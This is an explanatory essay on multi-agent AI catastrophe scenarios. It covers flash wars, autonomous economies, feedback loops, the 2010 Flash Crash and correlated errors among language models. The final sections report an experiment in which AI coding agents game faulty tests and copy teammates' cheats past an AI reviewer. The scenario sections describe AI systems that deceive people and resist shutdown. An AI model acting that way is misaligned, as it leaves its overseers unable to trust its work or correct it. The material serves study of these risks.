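# Flash wars and autonomous economies: how multi-agent AI catastrophe scenarios are built

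## The two scenarios and where they come from

Multi-agent AI catastrophe scenarios describe how interactions among many AI systems could cause great harm without any single system setting out to cause it. Most AI safety research examines one system at a time, to see whether it is reliable and does what its makers want. Two multi-agent scenarios have become well known. In a flash war, automated systems start or escalate an armed conflict faster than people can intervene. In an autonomous economy, AI systems make most decisions about production and trade, and people can no longer direct the economy.

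The actors in both scenarios are AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions over time with limited supervision. For example, a program is an agent if it monitors a warehouse's stock for months, orders replacements and haggles with suppliers while a manager glances at a monthly summary, but not if it only answers a question about the stock. The principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case the company that owns the warehouse. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use both terms in much the same way, though they concede that the line between an AI agent and other AI systems is not always clear. The distinction between agent and principal matters because an agent can serve its principal faithfully and still take part in a disaster, since its principal's rivals have agents too.

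### "Automated Warfare" and "Autonomous Economy"

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contains both stories. It is a survey written for a wide audience by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs, and includes short fictional stories to help readers picture the processes involved. The war and economy stories are both in the chapter on races, which covers dangers caused by competition between states or companies, while rogue AIs are covered in a separate chapter.

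In "Automated Warfare", militaries first use AI systems as advisers, giving them intelligence about an opponent's arms and strategy and asking for the most promising plan. The systems make better decisions than the officers, so the officers give them more influence. Meanwhile, international tension is rising, and a new technology makes attacks faster and stealthier. Military leaders fear a surprise attack that would do decisive damage before they could respond. Their own procedures seem too slow, so they reluctantly give AI more and more control over retaliation. For years they had insisted on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each major decision, but that person gradually disappears from the chain of command on all sides.

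The leaders in the story know that a malfunction could set off an escalation nobody wants. They would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Then one system wrongly detects an attack and immediately strikes back, as it is authorized to do. The other side's systems retaliate automatically, and further waves of attacks follow. The people trying to respond cannot find the cause because the systems are opaque. By the time they work out how the war began, it is over, and both sides are devastated.

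Only the last part of this scenario is fast. The handover takes years, and the false alarm would be a minor incident if nobody had given the system permission to act on it. The scenario therefore depends on two claims. The first is that states would delegate retaliation, which Hendrycks and colleagues argue from competitive pressure. The second is that a false alarm would grow as it passed back and forth, though it might just as well die out. They support this claim by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs amplified a fall in US share prices within minutes.

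"Autonomous Economy" starts with people letting AI systems draft their emails. They find that the systems do it faster and better, and hand over more jobs with less and less supervision. Companies then automate whole departments to gain an edge, and their competitors follow to avoid going under. By this point a kind of natural selection is at work, because people make more copies of the models that perform best. If deception or self-preservation helps a model perform, people spread those traits without meaning to. Systems that charm their users, for instance, get copied widely and become hard to remove.

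As the AI systems take over more decisions, they deal increasingly with each other, and business becomes too fast for people to follow. This gives people a reason to hand over still more decisions, until the economy runs itself. People then have little reason to learn anything, so they lose the ability to look after themselves. They also lose the habit of cooperating with one another, because AI companions are easier company. Some come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, which makes the systems even harder to switch off. Selection for selfish traits continues unnoticed, and eventually the systems pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing.

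Hendrycks and colleagues call a trait "selfish" if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, even if the systems have no malice and are unaware that people exist. An AI system that puts someone out of work by doing their job well is already selfish in this sense. It is easy to accept that competition spreads such traits, because buyers are paying to replace labour. But the catastrophe also requires systems that deceive people, resist shutdown and disregard human welfare. The story assumes, without showing, that those traits confer a competitive advantage too.

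Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a milder ending, without starvation or hostile machines. Society provides for the unemployed, but it has gradually become so dependent that people no longer understand how their civilisation works or effectively control it. This version requires much less of the AI systems and is closer to the AI researcher Andrew Critch's earlier story of a "production web" of automated companies. It is also harder to call a catastrophe, at least until something goes wrong that people would need to fix.

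Neither scenario comes with a probability, but Hendrycks and colleagues do rank the underlying danger. They think that if humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe (one from which it could not recover), the most likely reason will be that states and companies failed to agree to end their AI races.

### Where the phrase "flash war" comes from

The phrase "flash war" predates the story. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, was using it by 13 April 2015, when he addressed a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. He had by then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's text of the talk, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), ends its argument with the line "A 'flash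 war' would benefit no one." Scharre reasoned that trading programs in the stock market had interacted too fast for people to step in, and that weapons might do the same. Since states are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, he wanted them to agree on "rules of the road" beforehand.

Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) drew the same comparison, without using the phrase, in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for delegates to the same meeting. They proposed "human circuit breakers", people placed to limit the damage when autonomous systems behave unexpectedly. They also said that some automation could steady a crisis, a point that tends to be missing from later retellings. Automated missile defences, for example, may reduce the incentive to attack.

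A year later, Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defined a "flash war" as a situation "where conflicts quickly spiral out of human control". He named unexpected interactions between autonomous systems and hacking as possible triggers. Behind both he saw a self-reinforcing cycle in which competition rewards speed, speed requires automation, and automation makes battle faster still. He also pointed to a weakness in his analogy with financial markets. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange, but war has no arbiter to call a time-out, which makes the military case worse.

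One of the six parts of Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* is titled "Flash War", and he asked people who worked on autonomous weapons about the risk. Heather Roff, then a research scientist at Arizona State University, thought the concern was valid and worried more about a network of weapons than a lone one. She gave the example of a border, such as that between India and Pakistan, where each side's patrolling machines have some permission to escalate in self-defence and are linked to other systems with their own permissions.

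Bradford Tousley, then head of an office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, liked the market analogy but did not share the worry, because missiles, ships and aircraft have to cross physical space. Even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, while a trading program works in milliseconds. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where a bad event can unfold at machine speed.

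Tousley's objection narrows the idea but does not refute it. Twenty minutes helps only if someone still has the authority to act in that time. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story, military leaders give that authority away in advance because they think they would take too long to respond. Physics limits how fast a missile war can spread, but how much of that time people can use depends on decisions made in peacetime.

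The term's meaning soon broadened. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article in the military journal *PRISM* with a fictional flash war between the United States and China in May 2024. National leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, and afterwards nobody is sure why it happened. Neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, so a ban on them would not have prevented the exchange. Hendrycks and colleagues later used the term more narrowly, for an error that sets off attacks and counter-attacks between automated defence systems too quickly for people to intervene.

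### Scenarios and mechanisms

A flash war and an autonomous economy are both scenarios, accounts of how events could lead from present conditions to a particular harmful outcome. A mechanism is a repeatable process by which certain conditions produce a certain behaviour, whichever scenario it appears in.

A motorway pile-up shows the difference between a scenario and a mechanism. In a possible scenario, a lorry brakes for a deer on a foggy November morning, the van behind hits the lorry, and within a minute forty vehicles have crashed. The mechanism is that drivers who follow too closely react late, so each has to brake harder than the driver in front. It requires neither fog nor a deer. On a clear day the same process brings traffic to a standstill without an accident, and an engineer can study it on a test track with a dozen cars. Nobody can test the full scenario, so one can only ask whether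 each step is plausible and whether the steps would occur together.

Hammond and colleagues focus mostly on mechanisms. Their 44-author report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, covers risks that arise only with several agents or change in nature when several are involved. They acknowledge the value of catastrophe vignettes but prefer smaller, concrete examples, a choice that others dispute.

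"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" distinguishes three ways in which a group of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, which is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of a language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Although each model was following a good rule, the two together failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. A pair without the special training failed in 2.

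Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. Wars and overfished lakes fit this definition, as would a town where everyone's AI assistant books a table at every restaurant and later cancels most of them.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is pricing programs that learn to keep prices high at customers' expense. Another example is an AI system that is supposed to check a second system's work but lets faults in that work through.

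Progress in AI should affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue those goals more effectively.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know things that others do not), network effects (a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group), selection pressures, destabilising dynamics (systems that adapt to each other fall into feedback loops), problems with commitment and trust, emergent agency (the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security (new ways to attack).

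A flash war is clearly a case of conflict, with destabilising dynamics as its main driver. The autonomous economy is harder to classify. It also counts as conflict on the broad definition if the competing firms and the people behind them end up with an outcome they would all have preferred to avoid. Its main driver is selection pressures. If AI-run firms came to favour one another over people, the scenario would also involve collusion. Making every agent loyal to its principal would not be enough to prevent either scenario, since Hammond and colleagues point out that loyal agents can still come into conflict when their principals' interests diverge.

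### A fast error and a slow drift

In both scenarios, competition persuades people to delegate more than they would like. In the flash war, a false detection then starts the fighting. Without it there would be no war that day, and engineers can at least look for the fault beforehand, though in Scharre's version, systems that all work as designed could still trigger one another. The autonomous economy has no single triggering event. Every system in it may do what its buyer wanted, and each purchase may make sense to the firm that made it. An investigator would find no malfunction to repair, and a rule that halts activity when some limit is crossed would work only if somebody had thought to set that limit years before. Speed matters in this scenario too, but as one more reason for people to withdraw.

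The flash war story assumes that:

- rival states give machines the authority to retaliate because each fears being slower than the other;
- a system sometimes reports an attack that is not there and acts on its own report without a check;
- each side's response provokes another at least as strong, so that the exchange grows;
- the exchange outruns the people who could stop it.

The autonomous economy story assumes that:

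- firms that automate drive out firms that do not, even when the work is management;
- people copy the AI systems that perform best, along with traits that make those systems hard to control or remove;
- AI systems come to deal mainly with each other, at a pace people cannot follow;
- AI systems can do nearly all the work that keeps production going, physical work included;
- people lose the skills, or the practical means, to take control back.

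## Feedback loops that outrun human intervention

Both scenarios contain a feedback loop. A acts, B reacts to A, A reacts to B's reaction, and so on until something stops the exchange. In the flash war, A and B are opposing defence systems, while in the autonomous economy they are rival firms, each automating a little more because the other has. Most such loops do no harm, because they die out or somebody intervenes. Whether a loop escalates out of control depends on how much the disturbance grows in each round and how many rounds happen before people can act.

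### Loop gain and intervention time

Suppose that B answers any change in A's behaviour with a change r times as large, and that A answers B with a change s times as large. One trip round the loop multiplies the original disturbance by the loop gain, g:

g = r × s

After n rounds, a disturbance of size d has become d × gⁿ, so it grows if g is above 1 and dies out if g is below 1. The value of g depends on both sides' reactions. If A answers every blow with half the force and B answers with triple, g is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the exchange escalates, even though A is holding back. If B answers with only 1.5 times the force, g is 0.75 and the exchange fades.

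The number of rounds depends on time. Let T be the intervention time, which is how long people need to notice the process, understand it and stop it, and let c be the time that one round takes. Then:

n = T / c

If a loop has a gain of 1.1 and people need ten minutes to stop it, a disturbance grows to 2.6 times its original size at one round a minute, and to about 300 times at one round every ten seconds. At one round a second, the formula gives a multiple with 25 digits, which no real process could reach because it would first run out of something, such as money, buyers or missiles. The formula describes the early growth but doesn't predict where it ends.

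Fast reactions can also calm things down sooner when the gain is below 1. With a gain of 0.9, sixty quick rounds shrink a disturbance to less than a five-hundredth of its original size. But a gain below 1 does not guarantee safety if every round does lasting damage. A first strike of size 1, followed by responses of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, adds up to ten times the damage of the first strike.

Since only the ratio of T to c matters, a slow loop can outrun people too. If firms take a year to respond to each other and a government takes ten years to change course, the loop completes ten rounds before the government acts, as many as a one-second loop that someone stops after ten seconds. The autonomous economy could escape control this way without any sudden event. In that scenario, T also grows over time as people lose the knowledge they would need to intervene.

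### The $23 million textbook

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen recalls in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first took this for a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, the prices of both new copies had gone up.

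Eisen worked out the rule by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, a loop gain of about 1.268, and they doubled roughly every three days. On his second day of watching, the more expensive copy reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same gain would bring it to $23.7 million, the price at which it peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97.

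At this gain, the price of a $100 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds. If the programs had updated once a day from the start, the price would have begun climbing in late February, and either seller would have had seven weeks to catch it. With one update a second, the same rules would have reached that price in under a minute.

Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. Eisen assumes that profnath owned a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than anyone else. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy, so it had to charge enough to cover buying one elsewhere and relied on its good customer ratings to attract buyers. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have adjusted its price once and stopped, so a test of one program alone would have found nothing wrong. Together, they raised prices repeatedly because the product of their two factors was above 1. If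 bordeebook had added less than 0.17% to profnath's price, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have gradually fallen.

Even a crude safeguard, such as a $500 price cap in either program, would have ended the climb from $100 within a week. The episode was also harmless because nobody had to buy at the listed price, and used copies were for sale alongside. The loop would have mattered more if another program had been buying.

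### Richardson's arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, described a loop of this kind long before anyone could automate it. He began to write down the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. The model has two equations, one for each country:

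dx/dt = ky − ax + p

dy/dt = lx − by + q

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time.
- k is the strength of the first country's reaction to the second country's arms, and l is the strength of the second country's reaction to the first's.
- a and b stand for "fatigue", the drag that the burden of a country's own arms puts on further growth.
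- p and q are constant "grievances", which push each country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Richardson wrote them as g and h, but g already stands for loop gain.

The first country's arms stop changing when ky − ax + p = 0, so x settles at (ky + p)/a. Each extra unit of arms in the second country therefore raises the first country's level by k/a, and each extra unit in the first raises the second's by l/b. Multiplying these two effects gives the loop gain, kl/ab. The gain is above 1 when kl is greater than ab, which is Richardson's condition for an unstable arms race, in which mutual fear outweighs the cost of arming.

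A small change in fatigue can make a stable arms race unstable. If k, l, p and q all equal 1 and the fatigue terms a and b are both 2, each country settles at 1 unit of arms. If fatigue falls to 1.1, they settle at 10 units. If it falls to 0.9, they never settle, and arms grow exponentially. The grievances affect how heavily armed a stable balance is, but not whether the race is stable, so two countries with little ill will toward each other can still have an unstable arms race if both react strongly.

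Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. Suppose every country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6 and has a fatigue of 1. Any two of them have a loop gain of 0.36, well within the stable range. But when all three are equally armed, the other two push each country with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue of 1, so the arms race escalates. Testing AI agents in pairs can therefore miss an instability that appears in a larger group.

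The model has a weak record of describing real arms races. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for it. Smith objects that spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this type in spending data. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. An unstable race could also, in principle, end in bankruptcy rather than war.

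Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". People often do stop to think, which may be one reason the model fits them badly. It should fit programs with fixed rules better. The two booksellers' software applied its multipliers to several decimal places for more than a week, until a person looked at the prices.

It might seem to follow that slower reactions are always safer, but delay can do harm too. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which each country responds to the levels of arms as they stood some time ago, its own level included. They proved that even when ab is greater than kl, the balance is stable only if the delay is shorter than

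π / (4(ab − kl)) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

This limit is a third of the one an earlier researcher calculated. In the example where a and b are 2 and k and l are 1, with time in years, the limit is about six months. If the delay is longer, a country keeps building after it has reached the balance, notices too late, and then cuts too far. The two countries swing above and below the balance instead of settling.

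Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond this limit peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This claim is stronger than their mathematics supports, since the mathematics also allows steady cycles in which arms levels rise and fall around the balance without escalating indefinitely. But they do identify a problem that faster machines alone would not solve, which is that restraint has to arrive in time. For simplicity, they give every reaction the same delay, whereas a military might automate its response to an enemy and leave the decision to hold back to a committee.

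### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems acting too fast for people to intervene comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe. In four and a half minutes from 2:41 p.m. Eastern time, they dropped another 5 or 6 per cent, and within half an hour most had recovered. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together, and their findings of 30 September 2010 are part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

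According to the investigators, the trouble began at 2:32 in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. No trader had changed its position in E-minis by so much in one day since the start of the year. The company left the selling to a program, which was set a target of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be finished.

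This rule created a loop, as the economist Donald Marron noted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The program's sales added to trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. If each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in all, including the sale itself, the next minute's target rose by 0.09 × m contracts. For the loop to grow by itself, m had to be above 11, which would have required other traders to resell the same contracts many times very quickly.

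High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long, were among the first to buy from the fund. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought. With few other buyers, they traded the contracts back and forth among themselves, which the investigators called a "hot potato" effect. This kept trading volume high without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

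Falling prices created a further loop. They triggered some investors' standing orders to sell below a certain price, and potential buyers withdrew, so each new sale pushed the price down further. By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of what they had offered at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, said that in the last moments the price fell by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts.

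At that point the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to climb. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 E-minis were almost back where they had started, and most shares had recovered too.

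People had thirteen minutes between the start of the fund's order and the pause, enough time to switch off one program if they had known which one. They could not have reacted to the final half-second.

### How far the algorithms were to blame

High-frequency traders are usually suspected of causing the crash. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined their behaviour using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The paper sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for about 29% of trading volume on the day of the crash, compared with their usual 34%.

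Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how the fast traders' holdings moved with the price. The relationship was much the same during the fall as on the earlier, ordinary days. The slower firms that also earn their money by buying from sellers and reselling to buyers did change their behaviour. None of these firms could absorb an order of this size. Together, the fast and slow firms never held more than 6,000 contracts, while during the fall long-term investors sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

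In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues had concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. This is compatible with the later finding, because a program can follow the same rule every day and amplify a large fall only when one occurs. Just before the pause, high-frequency traders hurriedly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped sharply. In normal conditions, a sale like that would have found plenty of buyers.

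Others dispute the starting point. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex distributes market data, dismissed the fund's program as a red herring. Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that take whatever price is on offer, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite other researchers who found that about half of its orders did. In 2015 US prosecutors added deliberate manipulation to the list of causes when they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over large sell orders that he had never meant to complete. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, was probably right to say in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

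The dispute matters for the AI scenarios because writers on flash wars often give a simpler account of the crash. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton describe high-frequency algorithms as its main drivers. The trading records do not support that. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2017 study more cautiously, for the idea that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network. Even that idea fits the crash only loosely, since the fast traders do not seem to have made an error.

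Nobody has measured the loop gain of the crash, and part of the fall can be explained without a feedback loop. An order of 75,000 contracts in a market whose middlemen could hold 6,000 would have pushed the price down even if every trader had been human. But the order alone does not easily account for a fall of 1 per cent in half a second on 1,100 contracts, or for sales of Accenture shares at one cent. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can greatly amplify a large disturbance while each does what its owner intended, but poor evidence that they can do the same with a trivial one, as a flash war set off by a single false alarm would require.

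### Why five seconds were enough

The pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts automated activity when a set limit is crossed. CME's software stopped matching buyers with sellers if completing a chain reaction of automatic sales would have moved the price of an E-mini by more than 6 points. During the five-second pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The market then reopened as it does every morning, with an auction that set one price from all the waiting orders.

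Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out what is going on. The breaker worked because people had chosen the limit and the length of the pause beforehand, which cut T in the formula to almost nothing. The pause also reduced the gain, because it gave new buyers time to enter orders, and sales then moved the price less. If the same few buyers had returned to the same flood of orders, the fall would presumably have continued, just as the textbook's price would have climbed again from $106.23 under the old pricing rules. The market might have turned at that moment anyway, and with only one crash there is no comparison to rule that out.

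The shares that kept falling that afternoon provide at least a rough comparison. E-minis trade only on CME's exchange, so its pause stopped all trading in them. The New York Stock Exchange also paused trading in several companies, including Procter & Gamble and Accenture. But CME Group pointed out that because shares trade in many places, brokers' systems sent the orders on to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers. Accenture fell to one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-minis had resumed trading and begun to recover. CME Group had a commercial interest in the comparison, but the times support it. In a statement after the investigation, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses in all such markets.

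The exchange also had the authority to impose the pause without traders' consent. Because the halt applied to everyone, no trader lost an advantage by stopping. Nasdaq later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the market, so investors who had sold Accenture for a cent could get their shares back.

After the crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange adopted circuit breakers that halted the whole market, and after the flash crash of 2010, US markets added breakers for individual shares. Sudden moves still occurred in other markets, including a flash event in US government bonds on 15 October 2014.

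Hostile states lack all three conditions that made the pause effective. A conflict has no single venue, because fighting that stops at sea can continue in cyberspace. No authority sits above both sides, as Scharre noted, and nobody can reverse a missile strike after it happens.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that a circuit breaker depends on central control, which a battlefield does not have, and propose using a treaty in place of that control. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapon in use. Every military AI system would contain a breaker that paused or scaled back attacks when the measure rose too quickly, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise that an aggressor might stay just under the limit and take what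 it wanted, and reply that a better measure could detect this. They also accept that avoiding a wider war might mean defenders lose some ground.

The harder problem is getting both sides to trust the measure and the circuit breaker. A share price is a single public number, and an exchange can check that its own software has stopped. A state would also have to believe that its enemy's breaker had worked, just when it had the most reason to doubt it.

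In principle, one side could end the exchange without a treaty. The loop gain is the product of the two sides' reactions, so it falls to zero if either reaction does. The textbook's price came down this way when profnath changed its price and bordeebook's program followed. A state that stopped responding would break the loop in the same way, provided the other side was only reacting. If the other side had decided to attack, holding fire would leave the state exposed, and in the first minutes it may be unable to tell a reaction from a planned attack.

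## Agents that act alike and copy one another

The two booksellers' programs distorted only their own prices. Larger harm usually requires many agents to do the same thing at around the same time. This can happen through correlated behaviour, in which agents act alike because they share a model, data or a signal, much as people all over a city put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, without looking at each other. It can also happen through contagion, in which a behaviour passes from one agent to another, as when a few people start a standing ovation and others see them and get up too.

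The remedies differ too. Isolating agents from each other stops contagion, but they can still share a flaw. Using different models reduces correlated behaviour, but bad behaviour may still spread from one model to another.

### One agent ten times over

Suppose ten agents each make a mistake 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten err at once is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the ten are exact copies that see the same input, they all err at once 5% of the time.

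Most real groups fall in between. Suppose a corrupted data feed makes all ten agents fail on 1% of occasions. Such a shared source of failure is called a common cause. On all other occasions the agents fail independently, just often enough to keep each agent's overall failure rate at 5%.

| | At least one agent errs | All ten err |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Independent apart from the common cause | 34% | 1% |
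| Exact copies | 5% | 5% |

Each agent has the same error rate in every row, so testing agents one at a time could not reveal a difference between the groups. The common cause is rare, but it makes a total failure about 100 billion times more likely than among fully independent agents.

Copies do better in the first column because ten different agents create ten chances for something to go wrong, while ten copies create only one. So which group is safer depends on how many agents must fail to cause harm. A market crash takes many failures, so copies are more dangerous there. A flash war could start from a single false alarm. If every country's warning system ran the same software on the same data, false alarms would occur on fewer occasions, but every country would see one each time.

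Correlated behaviour also strengthens feedback loops. If 100 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, most of the orders cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 10 shares. If the traders are copies of one program, they all buy or all sell, and the imbalance is 100 shares. The price then moves much further, and every copy reacts to that movement.

### How alike language models are

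A group of firms that wanted independent agents could buy them from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much independence this provides. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models often agree simply because both are right.

Kim and colleagues took one of their datasets from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to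 more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models.

Some of the similarity comes from shared origins. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same underlying architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, though, accuracy mattered far more than the developer. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors. Having the same developer added only 2 points, but the estimates imply agreement of about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Picking the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less diversity than one would expect from using different developers.

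These figures don't measure the chance that two models fail together, since they leave out every question that at least one model got right. They may also overstate how much the models have in common. If one wrong option is especially plausible, many models will choose it, and if the answer key is mistaken, the best models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier. If similarity still rises with accuracy, current models are more alike than these, but confirming that would take new measurements.

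Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would also have rejected them.

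In another test, one model graded other models' answers. It overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. For the same reason, a second AI system checking the first one's report could miss an error, even if the two systems came from different companies.

### Cheating in agent teams

Contagion is easier to study in an experiment, because a researcher can control which agents see a behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Cheating included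 writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance, and counted 20,111 agents. Each working session counts as one agent, so a team member that worked for three rounds counts three times. The experiments covered five commercial models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about 16,000 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

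Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When that code included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work.

That gap probably exaggerates the effect of copying. Nobody assigned the cheats to teams in this experiment, and a problem that tempted one agent would have tempted its teammates as well. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the records, and the effect was still large. With no cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna already cheated 44% of the time, and with a single accepted cheat it cheated 96% of the time. The same change took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%.

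This high starting point probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. No agent in either group had seen another cheat, so the shared instruction was enough to produce correlated cheating, which contagion could then amplify.

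### Why agents copied, and what stopped them

Agents that see a teammate's cheat accepted might take it as permission to cheat, or they might learn from it how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal, so they seem to have also used it as a method for passing the test.

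Catching a cheat was not enough to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The reviewer and the workers ran on the same model, so the workers were copying cheats that their own model could recognise when it acted as a reviewer.

Early warnings reduced cheating more. When agents could see one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach a team before the system accepts anything.

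To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents wrote honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, a factor of about 1.4 per round. It reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

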